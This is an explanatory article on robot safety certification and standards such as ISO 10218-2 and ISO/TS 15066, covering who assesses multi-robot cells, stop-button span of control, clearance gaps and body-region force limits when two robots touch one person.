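# Robot safety certification and several robots in one space

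## What a robot safety certificate covers

Robot safety certification means checking robots, and the installations built around them, against written safety requirements. The maker, an installer or an independent testing body may do the checking. The resulting document covers one particular thing, such as a robot arm, a fenced factory cell or a model of household robot.

It is less obvious what happens when several robots share a space and nobody planned them together. A resident might own two humanoid robots from different makers, each built to limit how hard it can press on a person. Both robots keep to their limits, but one steadies the resident by the shoulder while the other reaches past for a tray and leans on the resident's back. The question is whether anyone has assessed the combined force, which is the total mechanical effect on one person of two or more robots touching them at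 the same time.

Such a household is rare today, if it exists. The company 1X takes pre-orders for its home humanoid NEO at $20,000 and has planned its first US deliveries for 2026, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, which treats these as company plans, not proof of widespread use. A NEO owner could also hire a second robot for an afternoon. Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaners in San Francisco for $30 an hour, under remote human supervision, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg warned that humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall, may thrash about while getting up, and can pinch people with their grippers. 1X advertises a soft body, low-energy movement and covered joints for NEO, but those claims don't apply to a rented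 cleaner working next to it.

### Standards, laws and certificates

A safety standard is a technical text that experts agree on. The best-known publisher is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. Its committees draft each standard, which is published if at least 75% of the member bodies voting approve it, according to the foreword to ISO 12100, its general standard on machine safety (ISO, 2010). Following an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the British edition of an ISO text on collaborative robots, warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

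Laws made by legislatures or regulators are binding. European Union machinery law sets fairly general essential safety requirements and leaves most of the engineering detail to standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products that conform to it are presumed to conform to the matching legal requirements, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft revision of ISO 12100. Adoption as a European standard is a separate step from this citation. According to CEN's *Robotics* (2025), the European Committee for Standardization approved ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, on 3 January 2025, and its members adopt such texts unchanged as national standards.

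Conformity assessment is the process of checking whether a product meets a set of requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* reserves the word "certification" for one form of it, in which an independent body gives written assurance that the product meets them. ISO does not certify anything or issue certificates, so an "ISO-certified robot" is one that another organisation has checked against an ISO standard. The testing company UL, for example, offers certification of household and commercial robots to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, and to UL 3300, a North American standard.

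A maker can also do the checking itself and sign the result. The joint ISO/IEC standard on suppliers' declarations classes this as first-party attestation and cautions against the term "self-certification" because readers could mistake it for a certification body's work. The International Accreditation Forum's *Self certification is not a real thing* argues that without a certification body, there is no unbiased appraisal and no evidence that competent people made a thorough one. But it accepts an open self-declaration as honest, since the company claims only to believe that it complies.

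Whether a self-declaration is enough depends on the law that governs the product. EU machinery law lets the makers of most machines declare conformity themselves, but involves outside bodies for certain listed higher-risk categories. The CE mark on a machine is the maker's own statement that it meets EU law, even where a laboratory's certificate supports that statement. Press releases tend to blur the two. AiMOGA Robotics' *World's First* (2025) announced "full CE certification" for the humanoid Mornine, based on certificates from the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland for machinery safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity. These certificates represent more third-party work than many makers commission, but they cover only one model of robot.

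### How a designer assesses a machine

Machine safety standards come in three types. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, give basic concepts and methods for all machinery. Type-B standards cover one safety aspect, such as safety distances or noise, or one kind of safeguard, such as two-hand controls, across many sorts of machine. Type-C standards, such as ISO 10218-2, give detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines.

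Where a type-C standard differs from a more general one, the type-C standard takes precedence. ISO's *Robotics* limits that priority to machines built according to the type-C standard. If a type-C standard does not cover a hazard, the general method of ISO 12100 still applies.

That method has a fixed order. The designer determines the machine's limits, identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each, decides whether the risk needs reducing and, if so, removes the hazard or reduces the risk. Risk here means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity.

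The maker of a home humanoid might start by defining the robot's limits, which include what it is for, how far its arms reach, how long its parts last and who will be around it, including children and visitors. The limits also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses the designer did not intend but can predict from human behaviour, such as hanging a coat on the robot. The maker then identifies hazards, such as the gripper pinching someone or the robot toppling. For toppling, the maker estimates how badly the robot would hurt a small child and how often a child is likely to be within range. If the risk is unacceptable, ISO calls for a design change first, such as a lighter body, then safeguards, such as a sensor that stops the arm, and finally warnings in the manual. The maker then repeats the process, because a fix can create a new hazard.

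A maker following this sequence may consider a second robot. ISO defines a hazardous situation as one that exposes a person to "at least one hazard", which allows for two at once. Designers must not treat a lack of recorded accidents as a sign of low risk, so they can't leave out the possibility of two humanoids squeezing a person at home just because it hasn't happened yet.

Other parts of the method, however, focus the designer on one machine and the people around it. The designer first sets the machine's limits, then looks for hazards within them. For the limits of space, ISO lists the range of movement, the room that people need, the operator interface and the connection to the power supply. The list is open, but it doesn't mention other machines. The passage on use mentions adjacent machinery, but only because the machine under assessment might harm the people operating that machinery.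 ISO also has designers run the risk reduction loop separately for each hazard and each hazardous situation, so they consider a combination of two robots only if somebody has first written it down as a situation.

ISO 12100 also divides protection between designer and user. The user is responsible for measures that depend on installation conditions outside the designer's control. ISO's examples are safe working procedures, supervision, permits to work, extra safeguards and training. In a factory the user is an employer, who can do all of this, but in a flat these measures fall to the resident.

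The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still current. ISO held a second vote on the draft revision in late 2025, and the catalogue lists publication for April 2027. The draft adds material on machine learning and cybersecurity but keeps the order of steps.

### Touching people on purpose

Industrial robots traditionally worked where people could not go while the machine was running. Power and force limiting (PFL) instead allows a robot to touch a person, as long as the force and pressure of the contact stay under set limits. The limits depend on the region of the body and on whether the person can get away. Transient contact is a brief bump from which the body part can recoil. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps the body part against something so that it cannot move away. In the wording that Certifico reproduces, this can be any other "fixed or moving part of the robot cell", which would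 include a table edge or another robot arm. People can withstand a much harder bump than squeeze, so it matters a good deal which kind of contact an assessor expects.

These ideas come from industry. ISO set them out in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification on collaborative robots, and has since moved the content into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. The specification, *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO, 2016), applies only to industrial robots, although ISO added that the principles could be useful elsewhere. ISO also expected the limit values to change. The evidence for personal care robots was weaker still. When ISO (2014) published ISO 13482, it noted that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury from impacts existed.

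Suppose the first robot in the flat nudges the resident in the chest. Its maker reasonably classed this as transient contact, since a person who is nudged steps back. But if the second robot is standing behind the resident, the resident can't step back and is clamped between the two robots, even though the first robot has done nothing differently.

### The unit of assessment

How much a safety assessment accounts for several robots sharing a space depends on its unit of assessment, which is the thing being judged safe or unsafe. Robot safety rules use several different units.

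The smallest thing a certificate can cover is the robot on its own. D2P Magazine reports that Mantis Robotics had its MR-1 arm certified to ISO 10218-1, which covers industrial robots themselves, and to ISO 13849-1, a type-B standard on the safety-related parts of control systems. ISO treats a bare industrial arm as partly completed machinery. It has no tool or task yet, so nobody can say how it will affect a person standing next to it.

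A robot application is the robot together with its tool, workpieces, task program and supporting equipment, and it needs a safety judgement of its own. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes a question that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots put to a safety conference: if a robot is force-limited and the application is handling a knife, is that an acceptable collaborative application? The arm may stay within its certified force limits, but an assessment of the arm alone doesn't cover the knife.

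A robot cell is one or more applications plus the safeguards that protect people, such as two welding arms behind one fence. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 used the term "robot systems" and left much of this implicit. The 2025 edition separates application from cell and defines both explicitly, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains. The Belgian technology centre Sirris advises testing on every cell, which makes sense if contact depends on the robot's surroundings.

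A product is what a maker sells under one model name, such as the humanoid Mornine. Household robots count as products here because ISO (2025) excludes consumer products, service robots and places open to the public from ISO 10218-2. A workplace is the whole setting in which people do a job, such as an assembly station where a worker and a robot arm share a bench. For collaborative robots, ISO calls for a risk assessment of the workplace as well as the robot system, so the assessment also covers the bench and the wall behind the worker.

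The assessment of two identical arms standing side by side depends on the unit being certified, even if the hardware and software stay the same. If the unit is the robot, one assessment effectively covers both arms, and the assessor has no reason to ask how far apart they stand. If it is the application, the second arm is included when it belongs to the same task and is otherwise treated as part of the surroundings. If it is the cell, both arms are inside the boundary, and the person who signs for the cell has to consider a worker standing between them.

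The definition of "machinery" in ISO 12100 also covers an assembly of machines that someone has arranged and controlled to work as a whole towards the same end. Two robot arms on one production line easily meet this definition. Two humanoids that a resident bought in different years and that run different software meet it less clearly, since sharing a kitchen may not count as an arrangement.

If the two robots do not fit, they are two products with two files, and the first robot's file can include the second only as part of the foreseeable surroundings. A careful maker could include it but would have trouble describing it. A factory integrator, who combines the equipment into a working installation, knows which two arms it is installing and can ask both suppliers for data. The maker of a household humanoid does not know what other robot the customer will buy, how much it weighs or how hard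 it pushes, and that robot may not be on the market yet.

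## Two robot arms in one factory cell under ISO 10218-2

In one example, a bench in a pump factory has a robot arm at each end. The left arm holds a pump housing still while the right arm drives in the screws. An operator stands at the unfenced bench, puts in empty housings and takes out finished pumps. Both arms have power and force limiting, and each came certified to ISO 10218-1.

A robot's restricted space is the part of its reach that its limiting devices allow. According to the US workplace safety agency OSHA's manual for its inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the restricted spaces of two robots can overlap. One robot can then hit a worker who is busy with the other, or the two can trap the worker between them. *Industrial robots* (2015), from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, adds that linking many robots makes production so complex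 that nobody can judge the hazards just by watching. For example, an arm that is standing still may only be waiting for another arm to finish.

### The integrator answers for the finished cell

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the arm as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 covers the system someone builds with it. European paperwork follows the same split. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains that a single arm comes with a declaration of incorporation, a document for machinery meant to become part of something else. The complete system, made up of "the collaborative robot(s), tools, workpieces and devices", is legally the machine and gets the CE mark. If the pump bench is one system, it therefore has two declarations of incorporation and one CE mark. Its type plate must show the integrator's name and address, and the arm makers' own plates don't meet this requirement.

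ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2011), the previous edition of Part 2, defines integration as combining a robot with other equipment or another machine, "including additional robots". The integrator is whoever does this and is in charge of the safety strategy, whether a robot maker, an engineering company or the factory itself. If the factory's own technicians bolt the second arm to the bench, they are the integrator. Roberta Nelson Shea, who led ISO's working group on industrial robot safety, warned in Machine Design that many factories buy equipment, put it together themselves and don't realise that Part 2 applies to them.

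The integrator's main duty is to carry out a risk assessment of the particular application. In 2011 ISO required the integrator to write down every task that people do at the cell and to consult the user about foreseeable dangers, including dangers to people who are only passing by. At the pump bench, the list would include loading housings, clearing a jammed screw, reprogramming an arm and wiping down the bench. For each task, the integrator has to work out where both arms could be.

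The scope of the new edition's 2020 draft, which ISO circulated for comment, covered misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The final 2025 text refers instead to misuse that the integrator could foresee. This change matters for two arms because only the integrator is sure to know about both.

### Why ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot"

The 2011 edition defined a collaborative robot as one designed for direct interaction with a human in a defined workspace. The 2025 edition doesn't use the term. According to its introduction, printed in BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), only the application can be "developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application". ISO's earlier definition of validation helps explain this. It defines validation as confirming with evidence that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use, and a robot arm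 on its own has no specific intended use.

The term "collaborative operation" is also gone. Nelson Shea (2022), in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, told robot safety specialists that there would be no collaborative mode or collaborative speed either. A manufacturer can still claim that an arm has power and force limiting. Part 1 sets requirements for that claim, and Part 2 sets separate requirements for using the feature in an application.

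The 2011 edition of Part 1 already contained this idea, but the new vocabulary makes it harder to overlook. Japan's labour ministry, MHLW, explains in a manual for companies that the robot is only a component of the final collaborative system and is not enough by itself for safe collaborative operation.

Because "collaborative" describes the application rather than the arm, adding a second arm creates a new application that the integrator has to validate, even if both arms are the same model. DGUV lists rebuilding, a new program and different parts among the changes that can alter the force and pressure on a person, and adding an arm would usually involve all three. It also tells users to include force and pressure in their regular inspections.

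### What the 2025 edition covers

ISO published both parts in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU's Official Journal listed them as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015. The listing had been in doubt because of a copyright dispute that followed a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. An integrator who builds the pump bench to the binding clauses of Part 2 can now rely on the presumption of conformity. National standards bodies in Europe have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards.

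The presumption holds only within the scope of the standard. ISO wrote it for workplaces where the public has restricted access or none, and where the people near the robots are working adults. Like Part 1, it excludes service robots and consumer products. Two humanoids in a flat therefore fall outside both parts, however closely their situation resembles the pump bench.

A maker of household robots could still apply the industrial rules voluntarily, but doing so would not bring the legal presumption. DGUV said in 2015 that the requirements for industrial robots may be applied elsewhere as long as no suitable standard exists, and cited Part 1 as the basis.

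ISO sells Part 2 for 227 Swiss francs, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The free preview includes the table of contents, the introduction and most of the scope, but not the wording of the safety requirements. The public has to rely on the 2011 edition, official summaries of it and the contents list of the 2020 draft for that wording. The headings below come from the 2025 edition, but the detailed requirements date from 2011 unless a newer source gives them, and ISO may have changed them since.

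### A stop button that reaches both arms

Clause 5.3 covers robot cell integration. Two of its subclauses deal with span of control, the set of machines that one control device acts on. Clause 5.3.2 covers it in general, and 5.3.3 covers it for the emergency stop.

At the pump bench, the left arm could catch the operator's sleeve, and the operator might hit the nearest red button, which is on the right arm's control panel. If that button stops only the right arm, the left arm will keep pulling.

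Under the 2011 rules, as MHLW summarises them, every control station that can start a dangerous movement needs an emergency stop. Pressing it must stop all robot motion and other dangerous functions in the system, including those at the boundary with other work areas. The system must also have a single emergency stop function that acts on all its relevant parts. At the pump bench, any emergency stop button would have to stop both arms and the screwdriver. In a large installation, the integrator must mark each button's span of control, for instance with a label, and the manual must describe it.

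Those labels are needed because a stop button doesn't always stop everything. ISO's layout rules allowed integrators to divide a cell into zones with local stops. This makes sense on a long production line, where a dropped part at one end is no reason to halt a robot thirty metres away. Local stops are much harder to justify when both arms can reach the same person.

A person triggers an emergency stop, while a safeguard such as a laser scanner usually triggers a protective stop. ISO grades the reliability of safety functions in performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). In 2011 it required level d for both kinds of stop unless a risk assessment justified something else. IBF Solutions reports that the 2025 edition sets the default at level c for an emergency stop and level d for a protective stop. The lower level for emergency stops is reasonable because people rarely use them, while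 a protective stop may be needed in every work cycle. An integrator can depart from the defaults after a more comprehensive risk assessment.

According to Nelson Shea, level d in the final draft requires the function to have either a fault-tolerant design known as category 3 or a rate of dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is about one in 260 years of continuous running. That figure describes how reliably the function works. Span of control is a separate decision, so an integrator could build a very reliable stop that reaches only one of the two arms.

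If a person's forearm is caught between two robot arms, stopping both arms won't free it, because the brakes hold each arm where it stopped. DGUV requires that people always have a means of freeing themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. With two arms, the integrator has to decide which brakes the switch releases. The integrator also has to check that a person with one free hand can reach the switch and that a released arm won't sink onto the person under its own weight.

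### Working on one arm while the other is live

Clause 5.3.4 is titled "Operational modes with multi-robot applications or robot cells". In automatic mode, a robot runs its program with the safeguards active. In manual mode, a person moves it with a handheld control called a teach pendant, normally at no more than 250 mm per second. There is also an optional high-speed manual mode for checking programs.

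The obvious danger is that the two arms are in different modes. While a technician leans over the bench to teach the left arm a new position, that arm moves slowly at manual speed, but the right arm is still in automatic mode and can swing in to fetch the next screw. An assessor who checked each arm separately might find nothing wrong, since each is behaving correctly for its own mode.

*産業用ロボットの安全規格について（主に安全性能）* (2015), a set of slides by Japan's occupational safety research institute (安衛研) on the 2011 edition, describes a technician programming synchronised robots one at a time while the others remain in a protective stop. At the pump bench, the right arm would stay still until the technician had finished programming the left.

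The 2011 edition also required an enabling device for each person inside the safeguarded space. The robot can move only while the person holds this switch in its middle position, and letting go or clenching it stops the motion. MHLW notes that all the devices in one space must work in the same way, but ISO let integrators choose whether a device controls the whole cell, a zone or one selected machine. If two technicians work at the bench, one at each arm, and each switch controls only the nearest arm, neither technician can stop the arm that the other is moving. A switch for the whole cell avoids this, but it interrupts both jobs whenever either person lets go.

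A supervisor at the production line's computer, outside the cell, might also start the right arm without seeing the technician beside it. Clause 5.3.5 covers local control, remote control and a single point of control. In the final draft, as Nelson Shea described it, the cell could accept only one source of control at a time. She expected the reliability requirement to be performance level a, the lowest.

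Wireless pendants can also cause confusion because no cable shows which arm each one controls. MHLW lists a requirement that the pendant make clear which robot it is operating, and 安衛研 describes a one-to-one pairing of pendant and robot. Someone could easily pick up the wrong pendant when two identical arms share a bench.

American industry has had separate guidance on this for two decades. *Teaching Multiple Robots*, technical report R15.106 from the robotics trade association RIA, covers programming several robots that share one safeguarded space. It interprets the 1999 US robot safety standard and gives examples of industry practice that the committee considered compliant. That standard is out of date because the US moved to the international requirements in 2012, so an integrator can use the report for ideas but not as proof that a new cell complies.

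### When both arms move together

Clause 5.7.9 covers simultaneous motion, which ISO's 2011 definition limited to two or more robots moving at the same time "under the control of a single control station". Their motion could also be coordinated by a common mathematical relation. The pump bench would qualify if one pendant moved both arms to lift a heavy housing together.

The hazard is that one command can move both arms, so the right arm may swing behind a technician who is watching the left gripper. In the draft of Part 1, Nelson Shea listed simultaneous motion as a safety function at performance level d, the same level as a protective stop. ISO evidently regarded unwanted movement of the second robot as a serious failure.

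If each arm has its own control station and program, the arms may move at the same time without meeting the 2011 definition. The integrator then has to rely on the general rules for cell integration and on the risk assessment. This case is less orderly because no common program keeps the arms apart.

Two arms that approach each other, each at the manual limit of 250 mm per second, have a closing speed of 500 mm per second, so a half-metre gap between them closes in one second instead of two. An integrator who expects the operator to step out of the gap should use the closing speed to calculate how much time the operator has. For a single robot on a rail, MHLW warns integrators to add the speed of the rail to that of the arm so that the tool stays within the manual limit. Nelson Shea described a similar rule for a single robot's additional axes in the new edition. Neither source describes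 a limit on the combined speed of two robots.

### The gap between the arms

For many years, the usual clearance for preventing people from being trapped was 500 mm. Under the 2011 rule, as MHLW describes it, the integrator used the risk assessment to find places where the robot could trap someone, and then had to leave at least 500 mm there for tasks that required high-speed manual mode. The integrator measured this clearance from the robot's calculated stopping position to walls, structures, fences and other machinery. For collaborative operation, 安衛研 gives the rule as 500 mm of escape space, or another form of protection where there isn't enough room.

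OSHA describes the kind of accident this rule is meant to prevent. A worker entered the restricted space of a robot in automatic operation, and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a post, described in the accident report as a "safety pole".

The current rule is in clause 5.4.5, "Prevention of trapping within the safeguarded space". The European annex that BSI prints links this clause to the Machinery Directive's requirement on the risk of being trapped in a machine. The freely available text gives no distance, so it would be unwise to assume that 500 mm still applies, or that it applies to the same tasks, without checking the full standard.

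A second robot counts as other machinery, but it is an awkward kind because it moves. The distance to a wall needs one stopping position, while the distance between two arms needs two:

gap = D − (r₁ + s₁) − (r₂ + s₂)

Here D is the distance between the bases of the arms, r is how far each arm may reach towards the other before it begins to stop, and s is how much further it travels while stopping. Suppose the bases are 1,800 mm apart, each arm may reach 600 mm towards the other, and each needs 50 mm to stop. The smallest gap is 1,800 − 650 − 650 = 500 mm, which just meets the old figure.

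If the integrator measures with the right arm folded back, extending only 200 mm from its base, the gap appears to be 1,800 − 650 − 200 = 950 mm. That figure is correct only while something reliably keeps the right arm folded. Once both arms are operating, the minimum gap is 500 mm again, and a slightly longer reach on either side would reduce it further.

A 500 mm gap is impossible for most of the work at the pump bench because the arms work on the same housing, and their tools come within a few centimetres of each other. The integrator has to protect the operator another way, such as by limiting force or stopping the arms when a hand enters the shared area. The clearance rule is still useful during programming, when the technician can move the idle arm back and keep it in a protective stop.

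### One cell, two cells or a production line

Clause 5.13 covers adjacent robot cells. Judging by the contents list that ISO circulated, the 2020 draft had no separate clause on them, and the committee added the heading later. The 2011 requirements already included safeguarding adjacent cells, according to MHLW, which doesn't explain what the integrator had to do.

The hazard is probably that a person who is safe from one cell can reach into the next, since the older edition treated this as a question of safeguarding. A technician might open the gate of cell A, which stops its robot, and then lean into cell B, where the robot is still running. The 2025 clause is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to cover particular layouts in much detail.

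Whether it applies to the pump bench depends on where the integrator draws the boundary. In 2011 ISO defined a robot line as more than one cell with the associated equipment, in "single or coupled safeguarded spaces". The same two arms could be one application, two applications in one cell, or two cells in a line. If two companies each install an arm as a separate cell, each may treat the other's arm as part of a neighbouring cell and do little more than keep people from crossing between them. This protects the operator poorly if both arms can reach the same standing position.

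The integrated manufacturing system is the level above the cell and has its own standard, ISO 11161. It is a group of machines that work in coordination, linked by controls and by a system for moving materials. The pump bench would belong to one if a conveyor brought housings from a milling machine and a common control system ran the whole sequence. Two cells that share only an aisle don't meet the definition, even if a worker in the aisle can touch both. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2 had a clause on the interface between robots and an integrated manufacturing system.

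### Forces from two arms at once

Neither the headings of the 2025 edition nor the public parts of the 2011 text mention adding the contact forces of two robots. The closest heading is 4.3.2, on risk assessment for contacts between operators and the moving parts of a robot application. Both arms at the pump bench are moving parts of the application, so the integrator would consider contact with both under 4.3.2.

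The 2011 wording is more explicit about who must address combined force. ISO noted that a robot system can create new hazards, such as crushing, shearing and impact, through its interaction with other machines. It required a risk assessment for the specific application to address these hazards individually. Judging by the public evidence, ISO leaves combined force to the integrator's risk assessment and does not prescribe a calculation.

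The European annex printed by BSI, which matches the clauses of Part 2 with the requirements of the Machinery Directive, fits this reading. It lists clause 5.3 under the reliability of control systems and under "assembly of machinery", which the directive places among its rules on stopping. For risks from moving parts, it lists the clauses on safeguards, tools and collaborative applications, among others, but neither 5.3 nor 5.13. The clauses for several robots seem to deal mainly with which arm a person controls and what a stop button stops. Contact with people comes under the rules for collaborative applications, which apply however many robots there are.

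Those rules cover one form of contact with two arms. A hand caught between the two grippers is in quasi-static contact, which has its own limit. The rules are less clear when the left arm presses on the operator's forearm while the right arm pushes against the shoulder. Each contact could be within the limit for its body region, but the integrator has to judge whether the operator can still pull away and whether the two pushes together could knock the operator over.

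An assessment of single robots can miss this, for example with the new robot classes in Part 1. Nelson Shea reported that in the final draft, a Class I robot weighs less than 10 kg and cannot reach a force of 50 N or a speed of 250 mm per second, even with no limiting function switched on. Because these robots are so weak, ISO sets much lower requirements for their safety functions. Two of them pushing a person in the same direction could exert almost 100 N, and each would still be in Class I.

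There is a reasonable case for leaving the matter to the integrator. ISO points out that hazards are often unique to each robot application and that it can't list them all. If two arms on a bench can never reach the same person at the same time, a compulsory sum would be meaningless. The weakness is that contact with both arms won't be measured if the risk assessment omits it. DGUV accepts that the measurements for a well-planned system may cover only a few contact scenarios, which the integrator selects from that assessment.

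In a factory, the integrator can often avoid the calculation. At the pump bench, a sensor could detect a hand in the shared area and hold the right arm still until the hand leaves. If that function is reliable enough, and the left arm can't trap the hand against the stationary right arm, the integrator can measure the left arm by itself.

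## What contact tests measure when two robots touch one person

To test a robot arm by itself, a tester runs it into an instrument that imitates part of the human body and compares the reading with a limit for that part. Both the limits and the instruments were designed for a single contact. They are still useful when a second robot touches the same person, but how useful depends on where that robot touches and what keeps the person in place.

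### Measuring when pressure starts to hurt

Engineers measure force in newtons (N), and a one-litre bottle of water weighs roughly 10 N. *Are collaborative robots safe?* (Malm, Salmi and colleagues, 2019) reports that ISO's robot standard had one general force limit of 150 N in 2006. A single limit is crude because people can bear much more force on the thigh than on the face. But when researchers at the University of Mainz reviewed the literature in 2010, they found no systematic, standardised measurements of pain thresholds on the human body.

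They then made their own, with funding from DGUV. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter*, tested 57 men and 43 women, all healthy and aged 18 to 66. Forty of them worked in the metal industry. The team chose 29 points on the body that matter for safety at work. They left out the eyes and larynx because of the medical risk, the female breast because of its sensitivity, and the feet because workers near robots wear safety shoes.

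In the tests that DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes, researchers held the body part still with aids such as vacuum mattresses while a machine pressed a blunt square plunger, 14 mm wide, against the skin. The force rose steadily by 5 N per second, or by 2 N per second at the jaw, temple and neck. When the feeling of pressure turned into slight pain, the subject pressed a button and the plunger withdrew. A thin film measured the pressure across the plunger's surface. The film didn't reach the corners, where the pressure was often highest, so the researchers had to estimate those peaks.

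Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the jaw muscle, the median subject felt pain at 15 N, and the middle 80% of subjects ranged from 9 to 26 N. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 N, with a range of 35 to 102 N. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds on average, while age made little difference within the group.

The plunger also left 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, none in the first round at any test point. Muttray and colleagues concluded that the damage probably builds up with repetition. They weren't worried about this in factories, because they didn't expect a robot to trap the same body part twice in quick succession. That is less safe to assume when two robots work around the same person and neither detects what the other has just done.

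They also noted that nobody yet knew the pain thresholds for clamping by soft objects. They were considering metal tools, but this gap matters more for padded household robots.

### Limits for each part of the body

In 2016, ISO published limits for collaborative robots in ISO/TS 15066, and DGUV reproduces the values in its guidance. The specification sets a pressure limit for each of 29 points on the body and a force limit for each of 12 body regions, and a contact has to meet both. The pressure limit mainly guards against edges and corners. The force limit matters for broad or padded surfaces, which can overload deeper tissue even when the pressure on the skin is low.

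Only the pressure limits come from the Mainz measurements. They correspond to the third quartile of the subjects' thresholds, so about three quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below the permitted pressure. DGUV's research institute, the IFA, based the force limits on a separate review of 180 sources, aiming to stay below the mildest grade of a medical injury scale. In its notes, DGUV distinguishes the two sources, although Machine Design's *The Basics of Designing for Safety with Collaborative Robots* describes all the limits as Mainz pain thresholds.

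Half the Mainz subjects felt pain at the jaw muscle at 15 N or less, yet the force limit for the face is 65 N. The figures are compatible because the small plunger concentrated the force, but a contact that meets the force limit can still hurt.

ISO set the limits for transient contact at twice those for quasi-static contact. DGUV calls this cautious, since the literature gave factors of at least two. The doubling does not apply to the head or face, and DGUV tells designers to rule out contact with the head. The table gives the force limits for some body regions, with the stiffness of the spring that imitates each region in a test.

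| Body region | Quasi-static limit (N) | Transient limit (N) | Test spring (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | none | 75 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 10 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 | 35 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 300 | 30 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 320 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 |

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls most of the 2016 limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. The German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019) completed three studies and proposed a full set of verified limits for clamping and impact. According to DGUV, a pendulum in the impact tests struck volunteers with increasing energy until they felt slight pain. The institute used statistics to estimate limits for the body parts it hadn't tested.

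In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, Annex M covers the limits for quasi-static and transient contact, and Annex N covers how to validate applications with power and force limiting. ISO labels both annexes "informative", which means they give guidance and don't add requirements. The main text also has clauses on power and force limiting and on verifying biomechanical limits.

ISO's free preview shows the annex titles but not the values. DGUV, the insurers' association, said in *Medical/biomechanical requirements* that the newer research would feed into the next revision, so some figures in Annex M may differ from the 2016 figures. The 2016 figures are good enough to work out how two robots' forces combine, but an integrator assessing a real cell needs the values in Annex M.

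### How a tester measures one contact

The test begins with the risk assessment's list of contacts to check, such as a gripper pressing an operator's hand against the bench. The tester chooses the body region and prepares an instrument to match.

The instrument DGUV developed has a deformable plate on top of a spring, and together they imitate how a particular part of the body compresses. For the abdomen, the plate is 21 mm thick and very soft, and the spring shortens by 1 mm for every 10 N. The spring for the hand is more than seven times as stiff. A sensor measures the total force, and a pressure film or similar device measures the pressure across the contact surface. DGUV found that changing the spring made only a small difference in practice, so it accepts the hand's stiff spring for every region as long as the robot can't reach the head or neck.

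The tester then fixes the instrument to a rigid stop and lets the robot run into it. For the test, the tester must either turn off any force or speed limit that doesn't count as a safety function or assume the worst case. The instrument records at least 1,000 readings per second, and a filter removes vibrations above 100 Hz.

In a clamping test, the force often peaks briefly when the robot hits, then settles at a lower level while the robot keeps pressing. For the chest, the limits are 280 N for the peak and 140 N for the steady force. The contact fails if the force or the pressure is too high. The usual remedy is to slow the robot down or lower its force setting, then add padding or a larger contact surface if the pressure is still too high.

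At the end of 2023, ISO published ISO/PAS 5672, a specification for measuring contact between robots and people. The instrument measures the force passing through one surface. If one robot can touch the chest while another touches the shoulder, the tester runs a separate test for each contact, and DGUV's procedure has no step for adding the two results.

ISO is also drafting a document on contact limits for machinery in general. The draft sorts contacts, such as a brief impact or a sliding contact, into five groups by type and frequency, but not by the number of machines touching the person.

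### Calculating the force of a bump

When a robot bumps into someone who is free to recoil, the person's mass affects the force. Machine Design gives two ways to account for this. The tester can mount the instrument so that it moves freely and has the same effective mass as the body part, or calculate the highest safe speed.

The calculation in ISO/TS 15066 treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The effective mass of each side is the share of its mass that takes part in the collision. Call these masses m_H for the human body part and m_R for the robot. They combine into one reduced mass:

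μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

The model assumes that all the energy of the relative motion goes into compressing the spring. If v is the relative speed, k the stiffness of the body part and F the highest force, then

½ μv² = F² / 2k, and so F = v √(μk)

Doubling the speed therefore doubles the force. If the effective mass is 40 kg for a person's torso and 60 kg for a heavy robot, the reduced mass is 24 kg. With a chest stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m), the force reaches the transient limit of 280 N at about 0.36 m/s, a slow walking pace.

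Malm and colleagues calculated speeds about twice as high for a 100 kg robot with a 10 kg load, at 0.7 m/s for the chest and 2.6 m/s for the hand. They assumed a fully inelastic collision, which gives lower forces than an elastic one. The twofold difference is large because the result decides how fast a robot may move near people. In both calculations, the hand can be hit at a higher speed than the chest because it is light and easily pushed aside.

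### Squeezing from both sides

If two robots press on a person's chest from opposite sides, each with 140 N, the compression is 140 N. The same is true of a person pressed against a wall with 140 N, because the wall pushes back with 140 N. Adding the two robots' forces would give 280 N, twice the limit, and overstate the compression.

The ordinary clamping test covers a person squeezed between two robots quite well, because the rigid stop behind the instrument stands in for the second robot. Two robots that each pass the test at 140 N won't squeeze a person between them with more than 140 N, as long as both keep to that limit.

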